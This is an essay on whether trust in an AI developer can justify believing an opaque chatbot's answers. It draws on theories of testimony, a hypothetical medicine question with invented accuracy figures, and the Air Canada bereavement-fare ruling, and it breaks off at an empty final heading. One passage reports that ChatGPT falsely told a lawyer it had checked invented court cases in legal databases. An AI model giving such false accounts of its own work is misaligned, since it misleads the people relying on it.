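# Whether trust in an AI developer can justify believing an opaque AI model

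## What a listener needs in order to believe an opaque AI model

A large language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People ask these models about medicines, tax rules and history, and very often believe the answers. They cannot see how a model arrived at its answer, and even the company that developed it cannot fully see this. One response is that nobody needs to look inside the model, because the developer chose its data, trained it to behave well and tested it before release. On this view, a person with good reason to trust the developer has good reason to believe the model.

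Whether that response works is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and more exactly a question about testimony. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone something, considered as a source of belief for the person told. Everyone knows their own date of birth this way. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning from other people's reports is more common and more useful than any other kind of reasoning, and that people could not live without it. Most philosophers agree that people learn from testimony, but they disagree about when a listener is entitled to believe what she is told.

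### Theories of testimony

A listener's epistemic burden is what she must have or do for her belief to be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute over the size of this burden with two cases. In the first, a friend whom the listener knows to be a highly reliable sports reporter tells her that her team won last night. In the second, a complete stranger tells her the same thing, and she has no particular reason to doubt him. She is clearly justified in believing the friend, but it is harder to say whether she is justified in believing the stranger.

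Reductionists, whose tradition goes back to Hume, hold that a listener's justification for believing a speaker reduces to what she has perceived, remembered and inferred. She therefore needs positive reasons, meaning evidence that the speaker is reliable on this matter, and that evidence must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief, such as news that the friend has taken to playing pranks, and it is undefeated if nothing else cancels it. On this view she may believe the friend, but not the stranger until she learns more.

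Anti-reductionists, who trace their view to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, don't require a listener to have positive reasons for believing testimony. She may believe what people tell her unless she has an undefeated reason to doubt it, much as she may believe what she sees unless something suggests that her vision is unreliable. So she may believe the stranger too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes the recipient's burden as relatively heavy under reductionism and relatively light under anti-reductionism.

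The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects both views. In *It takes two to tango*, Lackey (2006) argues that the listener needs some positive reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists ask for, and that the speaker's statement must in fact be reliable. Suppose the friend in the example never saw the score, told the listener that the team had won only out of hope, and happened to be right. The listener's reasons for trusting her are as good as before, so a reductionist can still call the belief justified, but Lackey cannot, because the friend's statement was a guess and not a reliable report.

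Critics of reductionism point out that a three-year-old has no independent evidence about her parents' accuracy, and that a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions seems entitled to believe the answer. The standard complaint against anti-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. Lackey's example, from her interview with Marshall, *On Testimony*, is fairly close to the case of a machine. A walker sees an alien drop what appears to be a diary in English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. She has no defeater, but she also has no idea whether aliens value sincerity, whether their diaries are fiction, or whether their word for "not" means what it means in English. Lackey concludes that the walker should withhold belief. A chatbot is a good deal less foreign, since it uses ordinary English and people have years of experience with its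 answers, but the reader's usual knowledge of what speakers are like may not apply to it either.

### Fricker on assessing the speaker

The most useful paper for this question is *Against Gullibility* (1994), in which the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker examines how much a listener can find out about a speaker. She set out to block an argument for the anti-reductionist view that listeners have a right to presume a speaker is trustworthy without confirming it. The argument's premises are that people gain knowledge through testimony and that it is not generally possible for a listener to confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy. It infers that testimony can yield knowledge only if listeners have this right, and concludes that they do. Fricker accepts the first premise but denies the second, which she labels the Negative Claim. She calls the presumptive right "an epistemic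 charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

Fricker's main point is that a listener needs to know only whether a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement on a particular occasion, which is often possible. The listener does not need to show that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker grants that nobody could do that without relying on things learned from other people, because every child acquires a language and a picture of the world by simply trusting.

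On Fricker's definition, a speaker is trustworthy if she is sincere, meaning that she believes what she says, and competent on the matter, meaning that if she were sincerely to assert that P on that occasion, then P would be the case. When a trustworthy speaker asserts that P, it follows that P is true. Fricker defines competence by what would be the case because she wants it to be a fact about the speaker, and a lucky guesser should not qualify merely because P is true. Someone who checks a speaker's answer in a reference book and finds it correct has learned from the book that P, but has not yet learned that the speaker was trustworthy. Many such checks do build up a track record that supports trusting the speaker next time.

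Fricker argues that listeners assess both a speaker's sincerity and her competence by working out why she said what she said. This takes ordinary psychology and mostly happens without conscious effort. Listeners can assume sincerity by default, provided they stay alert to signs of deceit in tone or manner. They can assume competence by default only on everyday matters that people rarely get wrong, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast or what is on the table in front of them. On anything harder, listeners need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. People rightly check a speaker's credentials more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

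A track record can also support trust, but Fricker ranks it below an explanation of the speaker and thinks we should go by the explanation when the two conflict. In a note, she alludes to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which trusts the person who feeds it every day until that person kills it.

### How a language model learns to answer

Explaining a chatbot's answer starts with its training. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe how the program receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It compares its prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to shrink the difference. It repeats this until the predictions are good enough. The text is mostly from the web; a briefing on chatbots by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2025) describes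 vast amounts of it, often scraped from across the internet. Whatever the model has learned about Paris, such as that it is the capital of France, is spread across the weights rather than written in as a rule by a programmer.

Predicting text accurately is different from stating the truth, because people write down mistakes and fiction as well as facts. When Heersmink used ChatGPT in March 2023, it gave 1815 as the year Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, three centuries after his death. By July it gave 1502. Models have improved enormously since then, but the example still shows how hard errors can be to detect. A user who did not already know roughly when Leonardo lived could not have recognized from the answer itself that 1815 was wrong.

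After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, using alignment procedures to try to make it behave as intended. Typically, people first write example answers for it to imitate. Then people, or other models following written guidelines, compare alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the kind of answer these judges preferred. For mathematics and programming, the developer can often reward answers that pass an automatic check. Elsewhere much depends on the judges, who will reward plausible but wrong answers if they cannot tell them from correct ones.

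Before release, the developer also runs safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do or tends to do harmful or unintended things. The developer usually publishes some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and limits.

### Secrecy, difficulty and ignorance

An AI model is opaque when nobody, except perhaps its developer, can see how it produces its answers. The term covers three different obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

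Some of a model's opacity comes from the developer's decision to keep information secret, which the developer can reverse. Heersmink and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Google would say exactly what data their 2023 chatbots had learned from or how they had selected it, so users could not tell which subjects the data covered well and which it barely covered. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared chatbots from four American and Chinese companies, of which only the Chinese firm DeepSeek claims to offer an open-source model. DeepSeek's technical paper made its training approach easy to replicate.

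AI models are opaque partly because the technology is hard to understand. OpenAI has published research papers about its technology, but most of its users could not follow them. Few citizens can check a climate model either, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a novice can still consider an expert's track record, her interests and biases, and what other experts think of her. A lay person can therefore rely on an expert's understanding, as long as some expert has it.

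A listener who does not understand an opaque AI model generally cannot rely on an expert who does. Specialists know how they trained a model and can describe in broad terms when it tends to go wrong, but they generally cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. By contrast, at least some experts understand how a thermometer or a scanner works and can vouch for its readings. Heersmink and colleagues use the philosopher Grindrod's phrase "epistemic responsibility gap" for the absence of any such person in machine learning.

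Human brains are opaque too, as Heersmink and colleagues concede, but a listener does not need neuroscience to understand another person. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis in philosophy, DuVall (2026) argues that people trust a neighbour's word partly because they assume she formed her belief in much the way they would have. They have a workable theory of other people, which is what Fricker's listener uses. It is doubtful that they have such a theory of language models.

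### How the Negative Claim comes back

A listener who applies Fricker's methods to a chatbot gets no help from its manner, because its prose is as smooth and confident when the answer is wrong as when it is right. DuVall adds that a listener can ask whether a friend has a reason to lie, but a model seems to have no reason to lie or to tell the truth.

Sincerity raises a deeper difficulty because it requires belief. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. Other philosophers think machines could have beliefs, and there is also disagreement about whether a machine can assert anything at all. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping competence but replacing Fricker's sincerity condition with "audience-orientation", which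 is responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on the source. This substitution is sensible, but it shifts the question from the model's state of mind to what its training rewarded, which the developer knows better than any user.

Competence is also hard to establish. Fricker's default presumption of competence covers things that people hardly ever get wrong about themselves and their surroundings, and few people ask a chatbot about such things. For most other questions, she would require the listener to have specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities, and a model's opacity hides much of what a user would need to gain that knowledge.

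A listener can still rely on the model's track record, since users and professional testers can check its answers. Fricker calls this the "barometer" approach, in which an observer correlates a creature's noises with events without treating the creature as an agent. She excludes such cases from testimony but does not deny that people might learn something from them. The Negative Claim therefore returns only in a weaker form, because independent confirmation of a model is possible, though mainly by the method Fricker ranks lower, extrapolation without an explanation of why the pattern holds. The extrapolation is also fragile, because a model may be less reliable on subjects that its training data barely covers, and a user who cannot see the data does not know when she is asking about one of them.

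An anti-reductionist could argue that people plainly learn things from chatbots and mostly cannot confirm that the source is trustworthy, so they must have a right to presume that it is. A reductionist will answer that these people are often just being gullible. Those who want to avoid both conclusions can look beyond the model for confirmation, most naturally to its developer.

### Trusting a company and relying on its product

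The phrase "trust in AI" has a broad and a narrow sense. The review *Trust in AI* (2024), by Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, uses "trust" broadly, to include a willingness to accept a system and believe its suggestions. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Annette Baier held that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. If a shelf that a person relies on to hold her books falls, she has no grounds for resenting it. Karen Jones concluded that nobody can genuinely trust machinery. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) reports this as the mainstream position and gives the usual explanation of ordinary speech, which is that a person who trusts a bridge is really trusting the people who built and maintain it.

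The distinction applies fairly clearly to chatbots. The listener relies on the model, and any trust she has is in the developer. This is institutional trust, meaning trust in an organisation and its procedures rather than in a person or a single statement. But the bridge comparison overstates how well the developer understands its model. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands up, whereas an AI developer is more like a builder who has tested a structure by driving many lorries across it, though nobody can fully explain why it holds. Such tests provide evidence mostly about cases similar to those tested.

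An institution also has its own aims. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that many parties stand behind a model, from data scientists to the managers who approve its release, and that their interests sometimes compete. DuVall suggests that AI companies' financial motive might count as a defeater, since truth is not their ultimate goal. That seems too broad as a general rule, because drug companies also sell for profit, and a company whose product misleads its customers may lose them. A commercial motive becomes a specific reason for doubt when a false or flattering answer is more profitable than a true one.

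Trust can also spread without good reason. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, observes that AI answers gain credibility simply by appearing inside search engines, email programs and document editors that people already trust. But the quality of an email program is hardly evidence that the AI answers inside it are true. Trust in a developer needs a better connection to the model than this to justify believing the model.

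### The argument under test

The case for believing an opaque model on the strength of its developer can now be set out in steps.

1. A listener is justified in believing a model's answer only if she has positive reasons to think the model trustworthy on that matter.
2. Because the model is opaque, its internal workings cannot give her those reasons.
3. Trust in the developer's training data, alignment procedures and safety evaluations can give her those reasons.
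4. So a listener who has that trust meets her epistemic burden, opacity notwithstanding.

Anti-reductionists will reject step 1, although they must still deal with any defeaters. Step 2 is hard to dispute at present, but it doesn't rule out track records or cross-checking, so trust in the developer is not the only possible basis for belief. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which faces at least three difficulties.

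The listener usually knows about the data, procedures and tests from the developer's description, which is itself testimony. Strict reductionists want reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, so they will not accept the description on its own. Fricker is more lenient and counts confirmation as independent if it does not rely on the word of the speaker being assessed. Whether the developer's description meets that standard depends on whether the chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement. If it does, the company is vouching for itself. Otherwise, the company is a second speaker, and the listener has to ask Fricker's two questions about the company instead: whether it is in a position to know how its model will behave, and whether it reports what it believes.

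An honest and competent developer might still be wrong about its model. Lackey gave Marshall an example with the same structure. A has excellent reasons to rely on B, and B tells A that C is an authority on wild birds. C then tells A that albatrosses have a larger wingspan than condors. The claim is true, but B was wrong about C, who is incompetent and believes it out of wishful thinking. Lackey denies that A's belief is justified, however good A's reasons were. If A is the user, B the developer and C the model, then trust in the developer is not enough unless the model is reliable. A reductionist can reply that A did everything anyone could ask of a listener. Even so, A would surely want to know how often B is wrong about people like C.

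The listener also needs reasons that bear on the specific answer she has been given. Safety evaluations mainly test for harmful or unintended behaviour, so a model could pass all of them and still get the date of a treaty wrong.

Even if trust in a developer can supply positive reasons, step 4 follows only where that trust is reasonable. There are three main proposals for making it so. The first is disclosure, in which the developer publishes what it knows about its data, training and tests. This directly addresses secrecy, but a reader who cannot check the publication still has to trust the company. The second is a full technical explanation of how the model computed its answer. This would reduce the ignorance that even specialists share, but most listeners would then depend on the specialists who understood it. The third is open release, which lets outsiders download the model and test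 it without the company's permission. In practice this often means releasing the weights, the numbers the model learned, without the training data or code. Outsiders can then test the model freely but still not know what it learned from.

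## An everyday chatbot answer under each theory of testimony

Suppose Nora takes a prescription medicine every day and now has a headache. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take a common painkiller, and it correctly answers that the two are safe together. Nora has no medical training. All she knows about the chatbot is that a large, well-known company made it, and she trusts that company. Theories of testimony differ on whether she is justified in believing the answer and how much her trust in the company contributes to that justification.

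### What trust in the company contributes

A reductionist will ask whether Nora can infer that the answer is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a model for such an inference, in which a friend reports that he has a new puppy, he usually speaks the truth about this sort of thing, and so he has a new puppy. Nora's version would be:

1. The chatbot answered that the two medicines are safe together.
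2. This company's chatbot is usually right about questions like this one.
3. So the two medicines are safe together.

Nora can read the answer on her screen, so everything depends on step 2, which only her trust in the company supports. She might reason that a large company can afford specialists, that it would face lawsuits if its product regularly poisoned people, and that she would probably have heard about it by now. This gives her some support, and some reductionists hold that a listener who knows very little about a speaker can still draw on the context in this way. But it shows only that the chatbot is not notoriously dangerous, and step 2 requires a good deal more. According to the encyclopedia, testimony varies in reliability from topic to topic, and a friend who is an excellent source on his own taste in music may be a poor one on politics. For the reductionist, Nora's trust is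 a positive reason to believe the answer, but a weak and general one, and a mistake here could put her in hospital.

For an anti-reductionist, Nora may believe the answer unless she has a reason to doubt it, so at first she does not need to trust the company. But she has probably heard that chatbots make things up, which gives her a reason for doubt, or a defeater. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears someone nearby describe the passing cars. He may believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning that the blindfold is transparent would remove his reason for doubt, and trust in the company could do the same for Nora. If she has reason to think that this company has largely fixed the problem of invented answers, the defeater no longer counts.

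Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require the listener to watch for defeaters, so that she would notice signs of unreliability if there were any. DuVall points out that a chatbot's manner doesn't reveal whether it is reliable, so bizarre content is the only warning sign left. Nora would notice if the chatbot recommended bleach, but not if it was wrong about two ordinary medicines. Her trust in the company doesn't help her meet the requirement, because the listener herself must do the watching. The company may well look for errors, but its staff are unlikely to be reading her conversation.

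DuVall also suggests that anyone who considers how a language model picks its words may always have a defeater, because people would not want to trust a process that chooses likely tokens. That seems too strong. Whether a process deserves trust depends on how often it gets things right. A patient who learns that her pharmacist's brain consists of cells exchanging chemicals gains no reason to doubt the pharmacist's advice.

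On Jennifer Lackey's mixed view, Nora's trust in the company can provide the modest positive reasons Lackey requires and help with the defeaters, but the answer must also be reliable, and trust cannot make it so. DuVall lists three further conditions from Lackey's later work: the listener must believe the statement because of its content, be a competent recipient of testimony, and be in a setting where reliable testimony is to be expected.

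Lackey illustrates the condition about the setting with a visitor, Marvin, who asks a stranger what city he is in. The stranger truthfully answers "Smithville", but he is the only honest person in town. Lackey denies that Marvin knows where he is, because he was lucky to ask the one person who would tell him the truth. DuVall thinks that chatbots fail this condition, citing studies from 2023 to 2025 that found them unreliable on many topics. Newer models may do better, and reliability surely varies by subject. But the condition gives Nora's trust another use. She would be in Marvin's position if she had picked a chatbot at random from an app store full of bad ones. If she chose this one because she had good grounds to think its maker careful, her true belief owes less to luck.

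### Magnus and the retailer's website

When an online shop's website shows that a product is out of stock, the American philosopher P. D. Magnus believes it, acts on it and would repeat it to anyone who asked, though he knows that such notices are sometimes wrong. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) doubts that anyone could trust a chatbot even to that modest extent.

The website is a useful comparison because a shopper can roughly explain why the notice is there. The shop counts its stock, the page displays the count, and the shop gains nothing by turning away a buyer. Nora has no comparable explanation of how the company's work led to this answer about these two medicines.

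One of the five methods Magnus discusses for judging online claims is to ask whether the source is an authority. He argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of what people write but not of the world they write about. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and found good evidence that it represented the state of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's play, any of which might distort its answer. This is probably the weakest part of his case. People are right to believe a thermometer, even though it has no concern for truth either. Chatbots are also no longer confined to what they learned in training. DuVall describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 searches the web for recent events and links to what it finds.

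He is more convincing about the other methods. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible, but with a chatbot this works only for rejecting absurd answers. In 2023 Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", a label that appears in only a handful of papers, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this answer is wrong, but "Yes, you may take them together" is plausible whether it is true or false.

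Another method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on the parts of a subject the reader already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This is sensible for an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's reliability ran out exactly where the reader's knowledge does. But ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and a terrible one of a closely related but obscure thesis. Nora could expect the same pattern, because she knows about the combinations of medicines that people often discuss, and a model tends to be most reliable about those combinations since there is more text about them. So it would not be much of a coincidence if her knowledge and the model's reliability ran out together, and a test on familiar cases will tend to overstate how reliable the model is.

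The remaining method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway may wonder why she needs the chatbot. If two chatbots disagree, Nora faces a problem that Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, compares to a layperson's problem of choosing between rival human experts.

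Magnus tested a model that is now several generations old, and he says his survey does not prove that chatbots can never be trusted. But his argument about calibration does not depend on the old model's errors. It implies that the answer itself gives Nora little basis for deciding whether to trust it, though she can still try to assess the company.

### Goldman's tests applied to the developer

Goldman's paper is about how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), which criticizes the whole project, grants that trying to settle the question herself is extremely unpromising for the novice, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts and finds five kinds: how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified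 judges think of them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right. The Parliament of Australia's guide *Expertise and public policy* recommends much the same questions to policy makers.

DuVall applies these tests to the models. The developer could be an expert on how its own model behaves, but it isn't a pharmacist, so applying the tests to the developer assesses a different kind of expertise. At most, they can establish that Nora should believe the developer when it reports that the model answers medical questions well.

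Nora is unlikely to follow the company's technical arguments, but Goldman suggests that a novice can still notice whether an expert has answers to critics. She could find out whether the company has replied in detail to researchers who reported medical errors. Silence would count against the company, but a polished reply would count for less than it would in a debate between two scientists, since a large company can pay people to write them.

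Agreement is the strongest evidence when people reached their views separately. If rival developers agree that chatbots are good at medicine, their agreement is weaker evidence because they sell the same sort of product. A pharmacologist who had tried the model on drug interactions and had no stake in its success would be a much better witness.

The company's engineers may have credentials such as doctorates in machine learning, which are evidence that they know how to train models. Approval of the chatbot for this purpose by a medicines regulator would be much stronger evidence, but Nora knows of none.

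The company gains nothing from falsely reassuring Nora about a painkiller and might suffer for it, so its interests give her little reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. It does gain from publishing a flattering accuracy figure, so she has more reason to doubt what the company tells her about the model than to suspect it of wanting the model to mislead her.

The most informative test for Nora is whether outsiders who checked the company's earlier claims about its models found them accurate. Someone who follows the industry could form a view about that. The company's record of making good phones or search engines is nearly irrelevant.

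Nora has done none of this work. She knows that the company is famous, but Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, which only means that many people believe you are an expert. Some people in the industry also think reputation is not enough. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that trust in AI agents should depend on properties that others can verify, including competence that the agents can demonstrate.

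### Taking the company's word for it

Suppose Nora now does some research. Nearly everything she finds will be more testimony: news articles, reviews, a friend's recommendation and the company's own reports. Many of the articles will repeat the reports. By a strict reductionist's standard, it is not obvious that she has gained anything.

This is an old objection to reductionism. C. A. J. Coady argued that a listener who wants to check Alice's word may need Bill's, and then Carly's to check Bill's, until she either comes back to Alice or never stops. Nora's circle may be very short, because she relies on the company to vouch for both the chatbot and itself. Magnus describes an even shorter one. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked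 them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

One reply to the objection is that if Nora's trust in the chatbot's developer is unreasonable because it rests on testimony, her trust in her pharmacist seems unreasonable too, and hardly anyone accepts that. Her trust in the pharmacist also rests on testimony, including a certificate on the wall and the general belief that pharmacists have to pass examinations.

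Another reply is that Nora has some evidence of her own. If the chatbot's directions got her to the station, or its spreadsheet formula worked, she could see for herself that it was right. Goldman tentatively suggests that even small children have this kind of evidence about people. A child who hears "cat" can see the cat and see that the speaker is looking at it, so she learns early that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know. But Nora has never been able to watch the company look into drug interactions, and a working spreadsheet formula is only slight evidence that the chatbot is right about them.

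The objection is still partly right, as the comparison with the pharmacist shows. An examining board, a licensing body and an employer have each had their own chance to discover that the pharmacist is incompetent, without relying on her account of herself. The trouble with Nora's grounds is more that so much of the testimony comes from one interested party than that they are testimony. This is a matter of degree, and more outside scrutiny of the company would improve her position.

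### A good average and one answer

Suppose the company publishes an honest and correct accuracy figure for medical questions. Nora still has a problem, because the figure is an average over many questions and she has asked only one.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let 95% of the medical questions that people ask be common ones, which the model answers with 94% accuracy. The other 5% are about rare medicines or unusual combinations, and on these its accuracy is 55%. The overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.9205, or about 92%. For 10,000 questions the results are:

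| Kind of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,500 | 8,930 | 570 | 94% |
| Rare | 500 | 275 | 225 | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,205 | 795 | 92% |

The chatbot's answers to rare questions are wrong nearly half the time, which on a yes-or-no question is hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who asks a rare question and relies on the published figure expects an error only about one time in twelve. Rare questions make up 5% of the total but produce 28% of the errors.

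The 92% figure is true, and it is the right one for a person who knows how common each kind of question is but has no idea which kind she is asking. Nora often has some idea, though. If she thinks her question has probability *r* of being rare, she should expect an accuracy of 0.94 − 0.39*r*. If her prescription is unusual and she puts *r* at one half, that is about 75%.

The average is also a poor guide to progress. If the company raises its accuracy on common questions from 94% to 96% and does nothing about the rare ones, the published figure rises to about 94%, but people with rare questions are no better off. If it instead raises accuracy on rare questions from 55% to 75%, those people benefit greatly, but the published figure rises by only one percentage point. A company that wants a higher published figure therefore has little reason to start with the rare questions.

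Magnus similarly objects to any single accuracy figure because accuracy differs between chatbots, versions of the same chatbot and wordings of a question. A company may also change its model between conversations, so a figure that was correct in spring may not describe the model Nora uses in autumn.

A human expert's reliability is also an average across questions. A pharmacist with an excellent record will do worse on rare medicines, but a good pharmacist usually knows when a question is unusual and says that she will have to look it up. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* makes this a separate requirement on AI systems, called "epistemic humility", because a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize when it is unreliable.

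Suppose the company trains its model to answer all common questions but decline four out of five rare ones, regardless of whether it would have got those right. It will now give 45 wrong answers to rare questions instead of 225. An answer without a warning also becomes evidence that the question is common. If Nora thought her question was equally likely to be common or rare, getting an answer lowers the probability that it is rare from a half to a sixth, and raises the accuracy she can expect from 75% to about 88%. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it means that she mainly needs to trust the company about how well the model's warnings match its mistakes, and she can learn almost nothing about that from a famous name.

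### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Nora may have her own views about the two medicines. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with those views if the chatbot is more reliable than she is.

Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher, holds that when a person recognizes someone as an authority, the authority's word should replace her own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the main argument for this, which is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its view, and mixing in your own opinion can only lower your accuracy. Suppose the chatbot is right about 92% of yes-or-no questions, Nora's hunches are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chatbot will be right about 88% of the time, so she would do worse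 by backing her hunch.

Zagzebski was writing about human authorities, and Lange rejects her view as applied to AI. An authority can overlook something that the layperson knows, and an AI system with a strong record may look so infallible that its users assume it has taken everything into account. An opaque system may also give no usable reasons, so a user who discards her own is left with none. Lange proposes that the user treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among others. The user would defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

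If Nora has a kidney condition and did not mention it to the chatbot, the last of these applies. On Lange's view, she should tell the chatbot about the condition and ask again, or weigh it herself. It would be absurd for her to ignore the condition because the chatbot has a better record than she does.

In the ordinary case, though, both views imply that the user should defer. Nora has no medical reasons worth weighing, and deference is Lange's default. His view is closer to Zagzebski's than the talk of adding and replacing suggests, and the two differ mainly when the user knows something relevant.

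On the invented figures, Nora will be right about 92% of the time if she always follows the chatbot. If she follows it on common questions but takes the rare ones to a pharmacist who gets 95% of them right, her accuracy rises to about 94%. The argument for replacement assumes that a user cannot tell the good cases from the bad, but sometimes she can. A defender of replacement could reasonably answer that the chatbot was only ever an authority on the common questions. The dispute is then mostly about where the chatbot's authority ends, which is also the first item on Lange's list.

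Both views apply only to a source that has earned its authority. Lange thinks that few current AI systems have done so, and that some narrow medical imaging tools come close because they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Nothing Nora knows about the company shows that its chatbot is comparable to these tools.

### What a responsible user can do

Even if Nora cannot see inside the model and knows little about its record, she can still act responsibly. In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) explain what this involves for search engines. Search companies also keep their methods secret, and their engines may show two people different results for the same search. Miller and Record hold that a belief is justified to the extent that a person has formed it responsibly, and that people are not responsible for doing what they cannot do in practice.

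This limit changes with technology. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye, and that was good enough. Once cameras could record a close finish, a judge who did not look at the photograph was not doing the job properly. By the same reasoning, Nora's duties depend on what she can easily check.

Miller and Record distinguish three ways a person can fail to reach a justified belief, and Nora could fail in any of them. She might not read the leaflet in the box, though she should. She might read it and ask a pharmacist, and find that the evidence does not settle the matter. Or the belief might require an investigation that nobody in her position can carry out, such as tracing how the model arrived at its answer. She is not to blame for that last failure, but that does not make her belief justified, and Miller and Record say she may have to suspend judgement.

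She can usually get around the obstacle. Miller and Record point out that a user doesn't need to know how a secret algorithm works as long as she knows that it may be biased or incomplete and consults other sources. *Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* is also fairly optimistic, and describes four broad kinds of reasons people can acquire for trusting a device without inspecting its workings. Nora can easily consult the leaflet and the pharmacist, and the stakes are high, so on Miller and Record's view she ought to do so. Not knowing that chatbots make mistakes would probably not excuse her, since they think such ignorance is usually the user's own fault.

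Magnus could ask again why she needed the chatbot. One answer is that it can tell her what to look for and where to check. A leaflet is easier to read if she already knows that the active ingredient matters more than the brand name, and a link can take her straight to an official source.

When no other source is available, Miller and Record allow two responses weaker than believing the answer. Nora can treat the answer as raising the probability that the medicines are safe together, without fully believing that they are. Or she can believe only that according to the chatbot they are safe, which is a belief about the chatbot and not about the medicines. Miller and Record admit that this advice is not very satisfying, and it is even less so for Nora, who has a headache and has to decide whether to take the tablet.

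## Responsibility for what a chatbot says: the Air Canada ruling

So far, Nora's reasons for believing the chatbot have all been evidence that it tends to be right. Some philosophers think a speaker's readiness to answer for what she says can also give listeners a different kind of reason to believe her. If a company answers for its chatbot's statements, Nora might have this kind of reason even though she can't see how the model works. Courts have begun to decide when companies must answer for what their chatbots say, most famously in a case about a plane ticket.

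### The bereavement fare

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which gave the airline's actual policy that customers could not claim the rate after travelling.

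Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,630 and applied for the refund within a week. In February an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more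 trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The tribunal member found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The finding that Moffatt reasonably believed and relied on the chatbot's false answer comes closest to the philosophical question, but it concerns only the customer's conduct. Rivers did not ask how often the chatbot was right, and the airline told him nothing about what kind of system it was.

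### Later rulings

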